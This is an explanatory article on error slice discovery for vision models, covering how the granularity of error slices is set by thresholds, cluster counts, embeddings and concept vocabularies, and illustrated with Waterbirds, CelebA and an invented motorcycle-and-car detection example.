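# How finely to group a vision model's errors: granularity in error slice discovery

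## What an error slice is and what its granularity means

An error slice is a subset of a dataset whose members share a recognisable property and on which a model's error rate is well above its average. Most work on error slices concerns computer vision, where the members are photographs or single objects in photographs, and the model is a neural network that names what a picture shows or marks where the objects in it are. Some researchers use "weak slice" or "blindspot" to mean much the same thing. A slice discovery method is an algorithm that finds error slices without being given a list of subsets to check.

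A single mistake belongs to many subsets at once. If a detector misses a car that is on a wet road at dusk and has its left side covered by a motorcycle, the miss raises the error rate for cars on wet roads, cars at dusk, cars pictured with a motorcycle, and cars whose left side is covered by one. Granularity is how broad or narrow a slice is. It matters because engineers use slices to decide which pictures to collect more of or weight more heavily in training, and a slice that is too broad or too narrow leads them to choose the wrong pictures.

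### Why the average hides failures

In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues deliberately gave a classifier a weakness. They trained it to recognise neckties in photographs of celebrities, using pictures chosen so that neckties and eyeglasses mostly appeared together. They report that it was right for 99.1% of all people without a tie, but only 51.9% of those who also wore eyeglasses. Someone who saw only the overall figure would have had no reason to worry. Looking through the errors by hand is slow. The same researchers ran a widely used network over 50,000 images to pick out cars and displayed its 155 mistakes. Trends are hard to see among them, partly because several of the "mistakes" are cars with a wrong label.

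The standard classification example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so a network can classify most of them correctly from the background alone. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. After ordinary training, the network reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test pictures, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

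The two figures are compatible because Sagawa and colleagues weighted the average by each group's share of the training data, although they balanced the backgrounds in their test set. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) gives the training shares as 73% landbirds on land, 22% waterbirds on water, 4% landbirds on water and 1% waterbirds on land. If the worst group is the smallest, waterbirds on land, its 40% error rate adds less than half a percentage point to the overall error of 2.7%. Even if the network misclassified every bird in that group, its average accuracy would still be above 96%.

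Later networks still have a gap between average and worst-group accuracy. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 90.7% average and 64.9% worst-group accuracy under standard training. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports 88.8% average and 72.6% worst-group accuracy with CLIP, a network trained on images paired with captions.

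### High error and coherence

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, state the usual definition. Let every case have an error score, which may be simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A group S is an error slice if

mean error in S − mean error over all cases > τ

where τ is a threshold that the analyst sets in advance.

Other papers make the comparison differently. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses a ratio, set at 1.5 times the average error in most of its experiments. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compares the group with the rest of the data instead of the whole. *Distributionally robust self-supervised learning for tabular data* (2024) compares it with its class,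 so waterbirds on land are compared with all waterbirds. The choice matters most for broad slices, because a large group moves the overall mean towards its own. If a group makes up a share s of the data, its excess over the whole equals (1 − s) times its excess over the rest. A group that covers half the data must therefore differ from the other half by more than 2τ to count as a slice when compared with the whole.

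High error alone does not make a slice useful. A group containing every mistake has an error rate of 100%, but, as Gannamaneni and colleagues point out, an engineer learns nothing from it beyond the list of mistakes she already had. A random handful of misclassified pictures is no more useful, so *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) requires each slice to correspond to a single coherent group. Coherence is the degree to which the members of a slice share one property.

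The property must also cover the cases that the model gets right. Plumb and colleagues imagine a classifier with 90% accuracy on pictures of zebras with people. A discovery method that searches for errors might return only the 10% that the classifier gets wrong. Because all of these pictures show zebras with people, a reader would conclude that the classifier fails on every such picture.

Researchers disagree about what makes a slice coherent. Most accept visual similarity as enough. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) goes further and requires that the predictions in a slice be wrong for the same reasons. Waterbirds on land plausibly meet both standards. Pictures that contain a motorcycle look alike in one respect, but the errors among them may have several causes. A failure mode is one such cause or circumstance of error. Much of the dispute over broad and narrow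 slices comes from this difference between looking alike and failing for the same reasons.

### Embeddings, concepts and boxes

An algorithm needs some description of images to find what they have in common, and photographs rarely come with one. An embedding, the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent an image, can serve as that description. Training gives similar images embeddings that are close together, and clustering sorts the images into groups of near neighbours. Some networks, such as CLIP, also place text in the same space, so a phrase can be close to the images it describes.

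The alternative is to name concepts first. A concept is a visual property or object, such as "wet road" or "bus", that a person or program records as present or absent. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) writes these records in the form "bus = 1, car = 0". A concept-based method uses such records to build or describe its slices.

A classifier gives one answer per picture, while an object detector gives many, each a rectangle (a "bounding box") with a label. A predicted box is usually judged by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Yan and colleagues give 0.5 as the typical threshold for a correct detection. For example, if both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted one is shifted sideways by 50 pixels, they share 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000. The IoU is one third, so the detection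 fails even though the predicted box covers half of the true one.

A false positive is a box that the detector draws for an object that isn't there, such as a "car" box around a dumpster. A false negative is a real object that the detector fails to find correctly. Occlusion, where one object hides part of another, is a commonly suspected cause of false negatives.

### Three senses of granularity

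People use "granularity" to mean the unit a method groups, how specific the shared property is, or the number and size of the groups. These can vary separately. For example, a method may work on single objects and still return groups no more specific than "cars".

The unit in an error slice is either a whole image or something inside it. Methods that work on single objects or regions are called instance-level. The distinction makes no difference in Waterbirds, where each picture holds one bird. But suppose a street photograph shows ten cars and the detector misses one. That is one error in ten cases if we count by object. When Zhang and colleagues adapted an older image-level method to detection, they marked an image as wrong if any box in it was wrong. Under that rule, the nine correctly detected cars become part of a failure. Averaging over the picture instead understates the error, because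 the missed car counts as only a tenth of one. Yan and colleagues note a related weakness of whole-image embeddings, which cannot separate several detections in the same picture.

Specificity is how narrowly a slice's shared property is defined. Plumb and colleagues measure it by counting features. In their artificial pictures of coloured shapes, "a square and a circle" is a slice with two features, and fixing the circle's colour would add a third. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, likewise treat a slice as a combination of tags, where each added tag turns a parent slice into a more specific child. The child can't contain more cases than its parent, but the model may perform better or worse on it.

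Counting features does not capture relations between objects. "Car and motorcycle" and "motorcycle hides part of the car" involve the same two objects, but only the second includes a relation between them.

Requiring slices to be coherent favours specific ones. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) aims to make the slice as coherent as possible, and measures coherence by how many members of a slice are near neighbours in an embedding. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, this measure rose from the full set to slices with one attribute (blond hair, or male), and rose again for a combination of two. A narrower slice will therefore often score higher on coherence, even when the extra detail has nothing to do with the errors. Plumb and colleagues give an example: if a model fails on zebras in general, "zebras with people" is coherent but too narrow.

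Dividing the same pictures into more groups makes the groups smaller on average, and error rates in small groups are noisy. If a model errs on 10% of cases, about 7 in 100 random draws of ten cases will contain three or more errors, a rate of at least 30%, by chance alone. A random group of a hundred almost never has such a high rate. The smallest slices that Chen and colleagues keep have ten cases. At the other extreme, Gannamaneni and colleagues regard a slice that contains nearly all of a model's errors as probably too generic, since one property is unlikely to explain them all.

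### An invented example: the motorcycle and the car

In an invented example, a detector looks for 1,000 cars in a set of street photographs and misses 100 of them. One method reports the slice "motorcycle in the image". Another reports "motorcycle hides part of the car", which lies entirely within the first slice.

| Group | Cars | Missed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cars | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
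| Motorcycle in the image | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Motorcycle hides part of the car | 25 | 15 | 60% |
| Motorcycle in the image, but not in front of the car | 75 | 5 | 6.7% |
| No motorcycle in the image | 900 | 80 | 8.9% |

The error rate of the broad slice is a mixture of the rates inside it. If w is the share of the broad slice that belongs to the narrow one, then

broad error rate = w × narrow error rate + (1 − w) × error rate of the remainder

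which here gives 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 6.7% = 20%.

Gannamaneni and colleagues publish the same equation for a slightly different purpose, to study what happens when a program labels pictures imperfectly and the group it marks includes pictures that don't belong. In the example, "motorcycle in the image" acts as a poor label for "motorcycle hides part of the car", correct one time in four. In practice, the wrongly included pictures can greatly lower the group's measured error rate. They tested a network that should have recognised CelebA faces as persons but often classified people in hats as "artifact". The error rate was 38% among the 7,393 pictures that CLIP had labelled as women in hats, but 69% among the 2,947 pictures that human annotations put in that category. At least six in ten of the pictures in CLIP's group therefore did not belong there.

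Whether a method flags the broad motorcycle slice depends on the threshold. The slice is only 10 percentage points above the average, so with τ at 15 points, a method that searches only at the level of "motorcycle in the image" reports nothing. The narrow slice, at 50 points above the average, would have exceeded that threshold. With τ at 5 points, or with a cut-off of one and a half times the average, the method flags the broad slice.

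The description "motorcycle in the image" may be worse than no description, because an engineer who reads it will reasonably collect street scenes with motorcycles. If the new scenes resemble the old ones, three quarters of the cars in them stand clear of the motorcycle, and the detector already does better than its average on those cars. She would have to collect 400 cars to get 100 that help. She may also infer that the detector confuses motorcycles with cars, which is a different failure and needs a different fix.

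The broad slice's error rate depends on the test set as well as the detector. If the share of half-hidden cars in the motorcycle scenes rose from a quarter to a little over a third, while the two inner error rates and the overall 10% stayed the same, the broad slice would exceed the 15-point threshold without any change in the detector.

The narrow slice also has drawbacks. It contains only 25 cars, so its 60% miss rate is uncertain by roughly 20 points either way, against 8 points for the broad slice. It accounts for only 15 of the 100 misses. Its high miss rate also doesn't prove that the motorcycle causes the misses. Some of the 80 misses in scenes without a motorcycle may be cars behind buses or trees. If the detector misses those cars just as often, the better slice to define is "something hides part of the car". That slice is broader than the narrow one, but broadening the narrow slice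 to "motorcycle in the image" would not have found it.

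## Slices found by clustering embeddings, and what sets their size

A slice such as "something hides part of the car" is easy to check if someone has labelled which cars are partly hidden, but such labels usually don't exist. One family of methods works without them by computing an embedding of every picture and looking for groups of neighbouring pictures on which the model often fails. Most of the ideas date from 2020 to 2023, although a newer version, MCSD, appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. Each method has at least one setting that controls how large the groups are, and the right value is rarely obvious.

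### Many clusters within each class

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, a method for raising a classifier's accuracy on rare kinds of pictures that nobody has labelled. GEORGE needs only ordinary class labels, such as "blond" and "not blond". It trains a network on those labels and uses the activations of the next-to-last layer as embeddings. It then compresses the embeddings with UMAP, which reduces each one to a few numbers while keeping neighbours close, and clusters each class separately. Finally, it trains a new network to do as well as possible on the cluster where that network performs worst.

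The number of clusters matters a great deal. Sohoni and colleagues first tried two standard algorithms, k-means and a Gaussian mixture. K-means places K centres so that pictures lie as close as possible to their nearest centre. A Gaussian mixture treats the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. Both often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. This is a serious fault because the small clusters were frequently the rare pictures on which the network did badly. GEORGE therefore over-clusters, using more clusters than the standard choice.

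Over-clustering also produces meaningless groups, since some small groups have high error rates by chance. Sohoni and colleagues found that using too many clusters made the worst group look worse than it was and made the measurement unstable. GEORGE therefore filters out spurious clusters.

Splitting more finely than the known labels can still be useful. In a set of skin photographs, many benign lesions had a brightly coloured patch beside them, which made them easy to classify. GEORGE often divided the lesions without a patch into several clusters. In 70% of runs, one of these clusters consisted of at least 77% lesions that had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The network did worse on these biopsied lesions than on patch-free lesions in general. But in a set of handwritten digits, 60% of runs split the sevens into two styles of handwriting, a difference that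 may be unrelated to the errors.

The choice of embedding can affect a cluster's size even more than the choice of clustering algorithm. Only 6% of the blond faces in CelebA are men, and the network does poorly on them. When GEORGE used the network's own activations, every run produced a cluster that contained at least 88% of the blond men, but the minimum share of men in that cluster was only 14%. A cluster that exactly met both minimums would contain about 38% of all blond faces (0.88 × 6% ÷ 0.14). Sohoni and colleagues then used embeddings from BiT, a network that others had trained on a very large general collection of images. The minimums became 68% and 93%, and the same calculation gives a cluster with about 4% of all blond faces.

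The broad cluster understated how poorly the original network did on its worst subgroup. The network's accuracy was 40.3% on its worst true subgroup but 56.7% on the worst cluster from its own activations. Its accuracy on the worst BiT cluster was 33.9%, which is closer to the true figure but slightly too low. On the other datasets, however, GEORGE improved the worst subgroup's accuracy more when it used the network's own activations than when it used BiT.

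### Adding the model's errors to the grouping

Grouping similar pictures doesn't necessarily group the model's errors. One possible fix is to append the model's loss on each picture (a number that is high when the model is badly wrong) to the picture's embedding before clustering. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Domino* that this often failed, probably because a single number has little effect among hundreds of others.

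Their own method, Domino, takes three inputs for each picture: its CLIP embedding z, its true label y and the model's prediction ŷ. It assumes that each picture belongs to one of several hidden slices, and that each slice has its own typical embedding, mix of labels and mix of predictions. It then adjusts the slices to make the observed data as probable as possible, by maximising

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(slice j) × P(zᵢ | slice j) × P(yᵢ | slice j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | slice j)^γ

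The outer sum runs over pictures and the inner one over slices. The weight γ determines how much labels and predictions count relative to visual similarity. If the model predicts "no car" for 90% of the pictures in a slice and "car" for 10%, then with γ = 1 a missed car fits that slice nine times better than a correctly detected car that looks the same. With γ = 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used in their experiments, the missed car fits 9¹⁰ (about 3.5 billion) times better. This ratio is less extreme than it sounds because the embedding can have 128 dimensions, and each contributes its own factor to the product.

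A high γ therefore groups pictures with the same kind of error, even if they look rather different, while a low γ groups pictures that look alike, even if the model gets most of them right. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower γ when slices seem incoherent and to raise it when the model does well on them. In the motorcycle example, a low γ would tend to produce a "motorcycle in the image" slice that mixes hits and misses. A high γ would remove the hits, but it might also add missed cars from scenes without motorcycles.

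The number of slices is a separate setting. Domino fits 25 by default because many of them will describe pictures that the model handles well. It returns only the slices where labels and predictions differ most, comparing the overall mix of labels in each slice with the overall mix of predictions. A slice with ten missed cars and ten dumpsters that the model calls cars would score zero, because it has as many predicted cars as real ones. This is one reason Domino needs slices with a single type of error, and it starts the fitting from groups in which nearly all the pictures share one combination of true and predicted label.

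When more slices are fitted, each can be quite narrow. For the car classifier with 155 mistakes, Eyuboglu and colleagues fitted 60 slices to 50,000 images and asked for the ten worst. These included slices of car interiors, racecars, vintage trucks and police vehicles. The interior slice had only 15 images. Another slice had no visible theme.

Broad groups are sometimes enough. For some tests, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained networks on data in which they had planted a correlation, such as one between neckties and eyeglasses. On the resulting slices, Domino did worse than a baseline that sorts pictures only by true and predicted label, which gives four groups in a two-class task. If most people wrongly classified as wearing a necktie have eyeglasses, "false positives" already describes the slice well. On slices that were rare or had many wrong labels, Domino did far better than earlier methods.

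PlaneSpot, by Plumb and colleagues, shrinks the embedding so that its many dimensions don't outweigh the loss. For each class, it reduces the classifier's own activations to two numbers per image. It then appends the classifier's confidence in the correct class, multiplied by a weight, and fits a Gaussian mixture to the three numbers. A larger weight makes the mixture more likely to separate high-confidence images from low-confidence ones, much as a larger γ does in Domino.

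PlaneSpot then ranks its clusters by error rate times number of errors, and this ranking depends on how finely it has divided the data. Suppose it groups the 1,000 cars in the motorcycle example by whether the scene contains a motorcycle. The 100 cars in scenes with a motorcycle score 20% × 20 = 4, and the other 900 score 8.9% × 80 = 7.1. The 900 rank first, even though their error rate is below average. If a further split isolates the 25 cars behind a motorcycle, those score 60% × 15 = 9 and rank first instead.

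InfEmbed, from *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, groups test pictures by which training pictures affected the model's predictions on them. The influence of a training picture on a test picture is the estimated change in the model's loss on the test picture after retraining without the training picture. If two test pictures have similar lists of influences, the model is right or wrong on them for similar reasons, at least as far as the training data can explain. Since each list has one entry per training picture, InfEmbed compresses it to a short embedding, then clusters the embeddings with k-means.

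For a network's last layer, the measure of similarity between two pictures is

(y − p)ᵀ(y′ − p′) × xᵀx′

x is the picture's representation in the network, y its true label and p the predicted probabilities. The first factor measures whether the network errs in the same direction on two pictures, and the second measures whether their representations are similar. For example, a missed car to which the network assigns a 20% probability of being a car has y − p = (0.8, −0.8). The first factor is 1.12 when this car is paired with another missed car at 30%, 0.08 when it is paired with a correctly detected car at 95%, and −1.28 when it is paired with a dumpster that the network gives an 80% probability of being a car. The first factor therefore favors grouping misses together and separating them from false alarms, without a weight like γ.

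The user still has to choose K, and few people have a good basis for doing so. InfEmbed therefore has a variant in which the user defines what counts as a problem, for example accuracy below 85% and more than 20 cases. The variant splits the data into groups, then splits again only those that do not meet this definition. This tends to give broad slices. Suppose the first split of the 1,000 cars isolates the 100 in scenes with motorcycles. The detector finds 80% of them, so the variant reports "motorcycle in the image" and does not split the group further. With an accuracy limit of 75%, it would have split the group again and might have isolated the 25 cars that a motorcycle partly hides.

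### Searching for one region

Another approach is to search directly for the worst region instead of dividing the whole dataset. Greg d'Eon and colleagues introduced this idea with Spotlight. As Eyuboglu and colleagues describe it, Spotlight places a round, soft-edged region in the embedding space and adjusts it to maximize the average loss inside. Without a minimum size, the region would shrink onto the single worst picture, so Spotlight has one, which its creators recommend setting at 2% of the data. For 1,000 cars the minimum is 20, so a slice of 25 hidden cars is just large enough. With only ten hidden cars, the region would have to include at least ten others. Spotlight uses only the loss, so it can't tell a missed car from a false alarm.

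Spotlight's region has to be round. MCSD, the method of Yu and colleagues, allows any shape. It connects each picture to its ten nearest neighbours in an embedding, usually from CLIP, and looks for a set of pictures with high loss and many connections to each other. It gives every picture a weight w between 0 (outside the slice) and 1 (inside) and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn

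where lᵢ is the loss on picture i, qᵢⱼ is 1 if picture j is among the ten nearest neighbours of picture i and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of pictures. The first term rewards errors. The second rewards manifold compactness, which is the average number of a member's ten nearest neighbours that also belong to the slice. With λ = 0, MCSD would simply return the pictures with the highest loss. Yu and colleagues choose the λ that gives the most compact slice, provided that accuracy in the slice is at least 15 percentage points below the overall figure.

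The size limit α is a maximum, but Yu and colleagues prove that the best solution uses all of it. Adding a picture can only add loss and connections, so a smaller slice never scores better. MCSD therefore returns a slice of a fixed size, whatever the size of the failure. Yu and colleagues set α at 5% for datasets with fewer than 5,000 pictures and at 1% for larger ones. For a dataset of 1,000 car pictures, the slice has 50 pictures. If only 25 of the cars are behind motorcycles, at least half of the slice must be other pictures.

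Their tests on blond faces in CelebA show how much α matters. The network's overall accuracy on these faces was 76.4%.

| Slice size α | Accuracy in the slice | Compactness (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 46.2% | 1.00 |
| 1% | 19.2% | 3.31 |
| 3% | 22.8% | 5.84 |
| 5% | 33.8% | 8.09 |
| 10% | 48.9% | 8.07 |
| 20% | 56.6% | 7.40 |
| 30% | 67.7% | 7.54 |

At 1%, the slice has the highest error rate but little coherence. At 30%, the network does almost as well in the slice as elsewhere. Yu and colleagues set α from experience and leave a better way of choosing it to future work. Their choice of 5% may suit this dataset unusually well, because blond men make up about 6% of the blond faces and the sampled pictures in the slice were all of men.

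Compactness alone can't determine the choice, because it depends on slice size. The full dataset always has the maximum compactness of 10, since it contains every picture's neighbours. Yu and colleagues therefore make slices the same size before comparing their compactness.

At a fixed size, MCSD did better than the older methods. Yu and colleagues ran it on dcbench, a collection of 886 test cases released by Eyuboglu and colleagues. Each case has a trained network and at least one known error slice. They measured what share of a discovered slice's ten most typical members belonged to the known slice. MCSD reached 47% on slices from planted correlations, 61% on rare slices and 61% on slices with wrong labels. Domino came second, with 36%, 53% and 52%. MCSD was slower, at 39 seconds against 1.3 for about 3,000 faces, but the difference hardly matters.

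In one case MCSD's slice was also narrower than Domino's. Among faces without blond hair, the network's overall accuracy was 98.2%. Domino's slice consisted of women with brown or fairly blond hair, and accuracy was 82.1%. MCSD's slice consisted of women in pictures with a twentieth-century look, and accuracy was 75.7%. Here the narrower slice had a higher error rate, although Spotlight found a less coherent slice with even lower accuracy (65.9%).

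Yu and colleagues also applied MCSD to an object detector for driving scenes. The pedestrian slice consisted of night scenes. Average precision, a standard score for detectors, was 53.8% on this slice and 71.4% overall. On chest X-rays, the slice of ill patients contained only frontal views, and the slice of healthy patients contained only views from the left side. These slices are broad, and it is not obvious that the view causes the errors. But when Yu and colleagues added X-rays with the matching views to the training data, accuracy on the worst annotated group rose from 40.3% to 70.1%, while adding the same number of random X-rays raised it only to 50.0%.

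### Choosing the number of clusters

For methods that divide the whole dataset, the number of clusters does roughly what α does in MCSD. Two statistical criteria are in common use. GEORGE uses the Silhouette score, which compares each case's average distance to its own cluster (a) with its average distance to the nearest other cluster (b):

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A clustering's score is the average of s over all cases. It is close to 1 when clusters are tight and far apart. Neither distance depends on whether the model was right.

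In an invented example of what can go wrong, eight photographs each contain one car, and each photograph's embedding is a single number, its position on a line.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 21 | 24 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle in the image | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Light | day | day | night | night | day | day | night | night |
| Motorcycle hides part of the car | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
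| Detector misses the car | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

With two clusters, the first contains the pictures from 0 to 5, which form the broad slice "motorcycle in the image". The detector misses half of the cars in this slice. With four clusters, we get two narrow slices, "motorcycle by day" and "motorcycle by night", and the detector misses half of the cars in each. We learn nothing new about the errors from the finer clustering, because light has no effect on them.

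The Silhouette score is 0.85 for two clusters, 0.79 for three and 0.75 for four, so choosing the highest score gives the broad slice. Two clusters describe the positions reasonably well, but no number of clusters would match the single failure mode. The two missed cars are at 0 and 5, with two correctly detected cars between them, so any unbroken stretch of the line that contains both misses also contains both hits.

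PlaneSpot uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which asks whether an extra cluster improves the fit enough to justify its additional parameters. It selects the number of clusters with the lowest value of

BIC = m ln n − 2 ln L

where m is the number of parameters, n the number of cases and L the probability of the data under the fitted mixture. PlaneSpot describes each case by three numbers. If every cluster can have any elliptical shape, an extra one needs ten parameters: three for its centre, six for its shape and one for its share of the data. With 1,000 cars, the new cluster must then raise ln L by more than 10 × ln(1,000) / 2, or about 35.

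This is much harder for a small cluster. If the whole improvement comes from the cars in the new cluster, each car must become about 1.4 times as probable on average in a cluster of 100, and about 4 times as probable in a cluster of 25. BIC can therefore accept "motorcycle in the image" and reject "motorcycle hides part of the car", even if both groups are equally distinct from their surroundings.

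The result also depends on the amount of data. With 10,000 cars in the same proportions, the narrow slice would have 250 members, and each would need to become only 1.2 times as probable. An engineer who collects more test pictures may therefore get more and narrower clusters from the same detector, even though its failure modes have not changed.

### Differences that the embedding leaves out

The positions in the small example reflected motorcycles and light but not occlusion, and real embeddings can also fail to reflect a property like this. An argument by Sohoni and colleagues at first seems to rule this out. A classifier's prediction depends only on its final features, so if two kinds of pictures with the same correct answer have identical distributions of features, the classifier must do equally well on both. If it does worse on hidden cars than on fully visible ones, their features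 must therefore differ, and a larger gap in accuracy requires a larger difference.

The argument holds only for the model's own features, not for CLIP, which may give nearly the same embedding to two pictures that another network treats very differently. It also doesn't show that the pictures form separate clusters. And it covers only the difference between hits and misses, while an engineer also needs to tell one kind of miss from another. A car behind a motorcycle and a car far away may both give the network too little evidence of a car. Their features could then be close together, and the resulting slice would mix two failure modes.

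Whether to use the model's own features or outside ones therefore depends on the type of failure. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests of trained networks on everyday photographs, CLIP and BiT embeddings did about equally well, and both beat the classifier's own activations by nearly 15 percentage points. For planted correlations, the gap between CLIP and the activations was much smaller. A network that uses eyeglasses to recognise neckties has to represent eyeglasses, so its activations are useful for finding them. There may be no comparable signal if the network ignores whether a car is visible or half-hidden.

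Occlusion is particularly hard to detect with embeddings of whole pictures. Night changes almost every pixel of a street scene, and an X-ray from the side looks very different from one from the front, so MCSD's success in finding these differences is unsurprising. If a motorcycle moves half a metre and covers a car's door, most of the picture stays the same. The embeddings of the two versions will probably remain close to each other and to those of other scenes with motorcycles. A larger K or a smaller α would then divide the motorcycle scenes by light, street or camera angle before it separated the hidden cars from the visible ones. Some later methods change the embedding instead, by clustering single objects or the concepts a network predicts.

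## Slices built from named concepts: vocabulary, combinations and minimum size

Concept-based methods describe each picture in words before they look for errors. They build a table with a row for each picture, or each object in a picture, and a column for each named concept, such as "motorcycle", "night" or "wet road". Another column records how well the model did. A program then searches the table for combinations of concepts that go with a high error rate. Chen and colleagues call this approach "tag-then-slice". Domino and similar methods form a group first and look for a description afterwards.

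Every slice from such a search comes with a description, and if the table is correct, all its members share the listed concepts. How broad or narrow the slices can be depends on which concepts have a column, how many concepts a slice may combine, and the minimum slice size. *AutoSlicer* (2022), a search method for large tables, takes the last two as inputs. People often choose the columns much earlier and with less thought.

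### How a photograph becomes a row

The simplest option is a fixed list of names. *Slicing, Chatting, and Refining* (Zhang, Piazentin Ono and colleagues, 2024) introduced ConceptSlicer, which, according to the abstract, breaks images down into visual concepts and uses these as metadata in a slice search. According to Yan and colleagues, the concepts come from a predefined list, and ConceptSlicer checks for them by semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as "road" or "bus". A street photograph with a bus and a motorcycle but no car would get the row "bus = 1, motorcycle = 1, car = 0". If the model does badly on the rows with a bus and no car, "bus present, car absent" becomes a slice.

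Converting the segmentation into a table discards much of its information. The pixel map shows where the motorcycle is, and often whether it touches the car, but the table row records only that the image contains a motorcycle.

The evidence for ConceptSlicer in the abstract of *Slicing, Chatting, and Refining* is interviews with eight domain experts and machine learning practitioners, followed by fine-tuning the models based on their feedback. Interviews can show whether people find slices useful, but not how often slices match known failures.

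VCR (Visual Concept Reviewer) takes its concepts from the data instead. Xu, Dhanani and colleagues presented it in *Demonstration of VCR* (2024) and described and tested it at greater length in a journal article, *VCR* (2026). A general-purpose segmentation network, Segment Anything, first cuts each photograph into regions, and VCR discards those that cover less than 1% of the photograph. A variant of CLIP then embeds each remaining region. K-means groups the regions from all the photographs into clusters, and each cluster becomes a concept. VCR names each concept with the word whose embedding is closest to the cluster's centre, chosen from a list that the user can replace. When several clusters get the same word, VCR numbers them "tree_1", "tree_2" and so on.

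Each row in VCR's table is an object. VCR matches each predicted box with a true box, widens both by a margin (for example, 50 pixels), and counts the regions of each concept that overlap them. It also records the box's size, shape and position, and how many other boxes overlap it.

"Pole = 1" therefore means a pole on or near the car, which is narrower than a pole somewhere in the picture. Xu and colleagues showed VCR to six scientists and engineers from industry, who used it to study a detector's errors. The worst slice for cars was "pole present, road absent", where the average IoU was 0.218 lower than in the whole dataset. The experts saw from the photographs that the poles stood in front of the cars. They could not have learned this from the row alone, because a pole behind the car, or 40 pixels to its left, would have produced the same row.

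### What has no name cannot be a slice

In VCR, the user controls how fine the vocabulary is by setting the number of clusters. Xu and colleagues suggest that someone debugging a self-driving system may want separate concepts for different types of road sign, while coarser concepts may be enough for general object detection. They found that hundreds to thousands of clusters usually work well.

A finer vocabulary doesn't always give finer slices. In the demonstration paper, Xu and colleagues warn that if the concepts are too fine, the search may return few slices or none, because each slice must meet a minimum size. Suppose that the 25 cars behind a motorcycle in the earlier example are one slice, and that slices must have at least ten members. If K-means splits "motorcycle" into five concepts, such as scooters, sports bikes and parked mopeds, each concept may cover only five of these cars.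 All five slices are then too small to report, although the detector misses as many hidden cars as before. Xu and colleagues recommend reducing the number of clusters and running the search again. Users can also merge two concepts by giving them the same name.

The journal article includes a test of how much this setting matters. Xu and colleagues planted failures in 1,713 slices by moving the predicted boxes off target, then checked what share of a discovered slice's ten worst boxes belonged to the planted slice, counting the best of the first ten slices. The planted slices were of several types. Some depended on an object's surroundings, such as "person next to water", and others on its colour or the size of its box. For the COCO dataset of everyday photographs, the scores were:

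| Number of concepts | Surroundings | Box size | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 75% | 76% | 41% |
| 300 | 75% | 73% | 41% |
| 400 | 76% | 75% | 41% |
| 500 | 79% | 77% | 41% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that VCR is robust to the number of clusters, but the colour results suggest that adding more concepts cannot make up for a missing kind of concept. They attribute the low colour scores to the fact that neither the concepts nor the box measurements explicitly capture colour, and going from 200 concepts to 500 made no difference. Box size has its own column in VCR's table, and on planted slices of box size or shape VCR beat Domino by 26 to 47 percentage points across three datasets. On slices of surroundings in COCO, where Domino's embeddings also hold the relevant information, VCR led by less than one point.

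When the vocabulary has no name for the cause of an error, the search may report another concept that occurs in the same pictures. For boats, the worst slice in the expert study was "clouds present", with an average IoU 0.518 below that of the dataset. The experts found that clouds were irrelevant. The boats in these pictures lay close together, and some of the "true" boxes contained several boats. VCR can record crowding, but it has no column for careless labelling. An engineer who relied on the description alone would have collected more pictures of boats with clouds. The slice was still useful because it grouped similar errors, and the experts found the real cause fairly easily.

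HiBug2 has GPT, a language model that also accepts images, write a vocabulary for the task, rather than taking names from a list or from clusters. After interviewing engineers and studying common errors, Chen and colleagues divide the causes into those that come from the data, such as rare cases, and those that come from the difficulty of the task, such as occlusion, small objects or low resolution. For the data causes, HiBug2 shows GPT many pairs of pictures and prompts it to name attributes in which they differ. For the task causes, it prompts GPT for features that are likely to cause trouble in the task, such as things that make two similar classes hard to tell apart or lead to badly placed boxes.

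The attributes cover the main object, the background and the image as a whole. GPT then lists the possible values, or tags, of each attribute without access to the data, and adds more based on a sample. Finally, it gives every picture in the dataset one tag per attribute. This takes about six seconds per picture, or half an hour for 10,000 pictures when 50 queries run at once.

Writing the list of tags first is meant to keep them at one level of detail. HiBug, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, took its tags directly from the pictures. For a dataset of people, its age tags included "young", "teens" and "12". A twelve-year-old could fall into any of the three groups, and a weakness on children would then be spread over several slices, each smaller and perhaps harder to notice.

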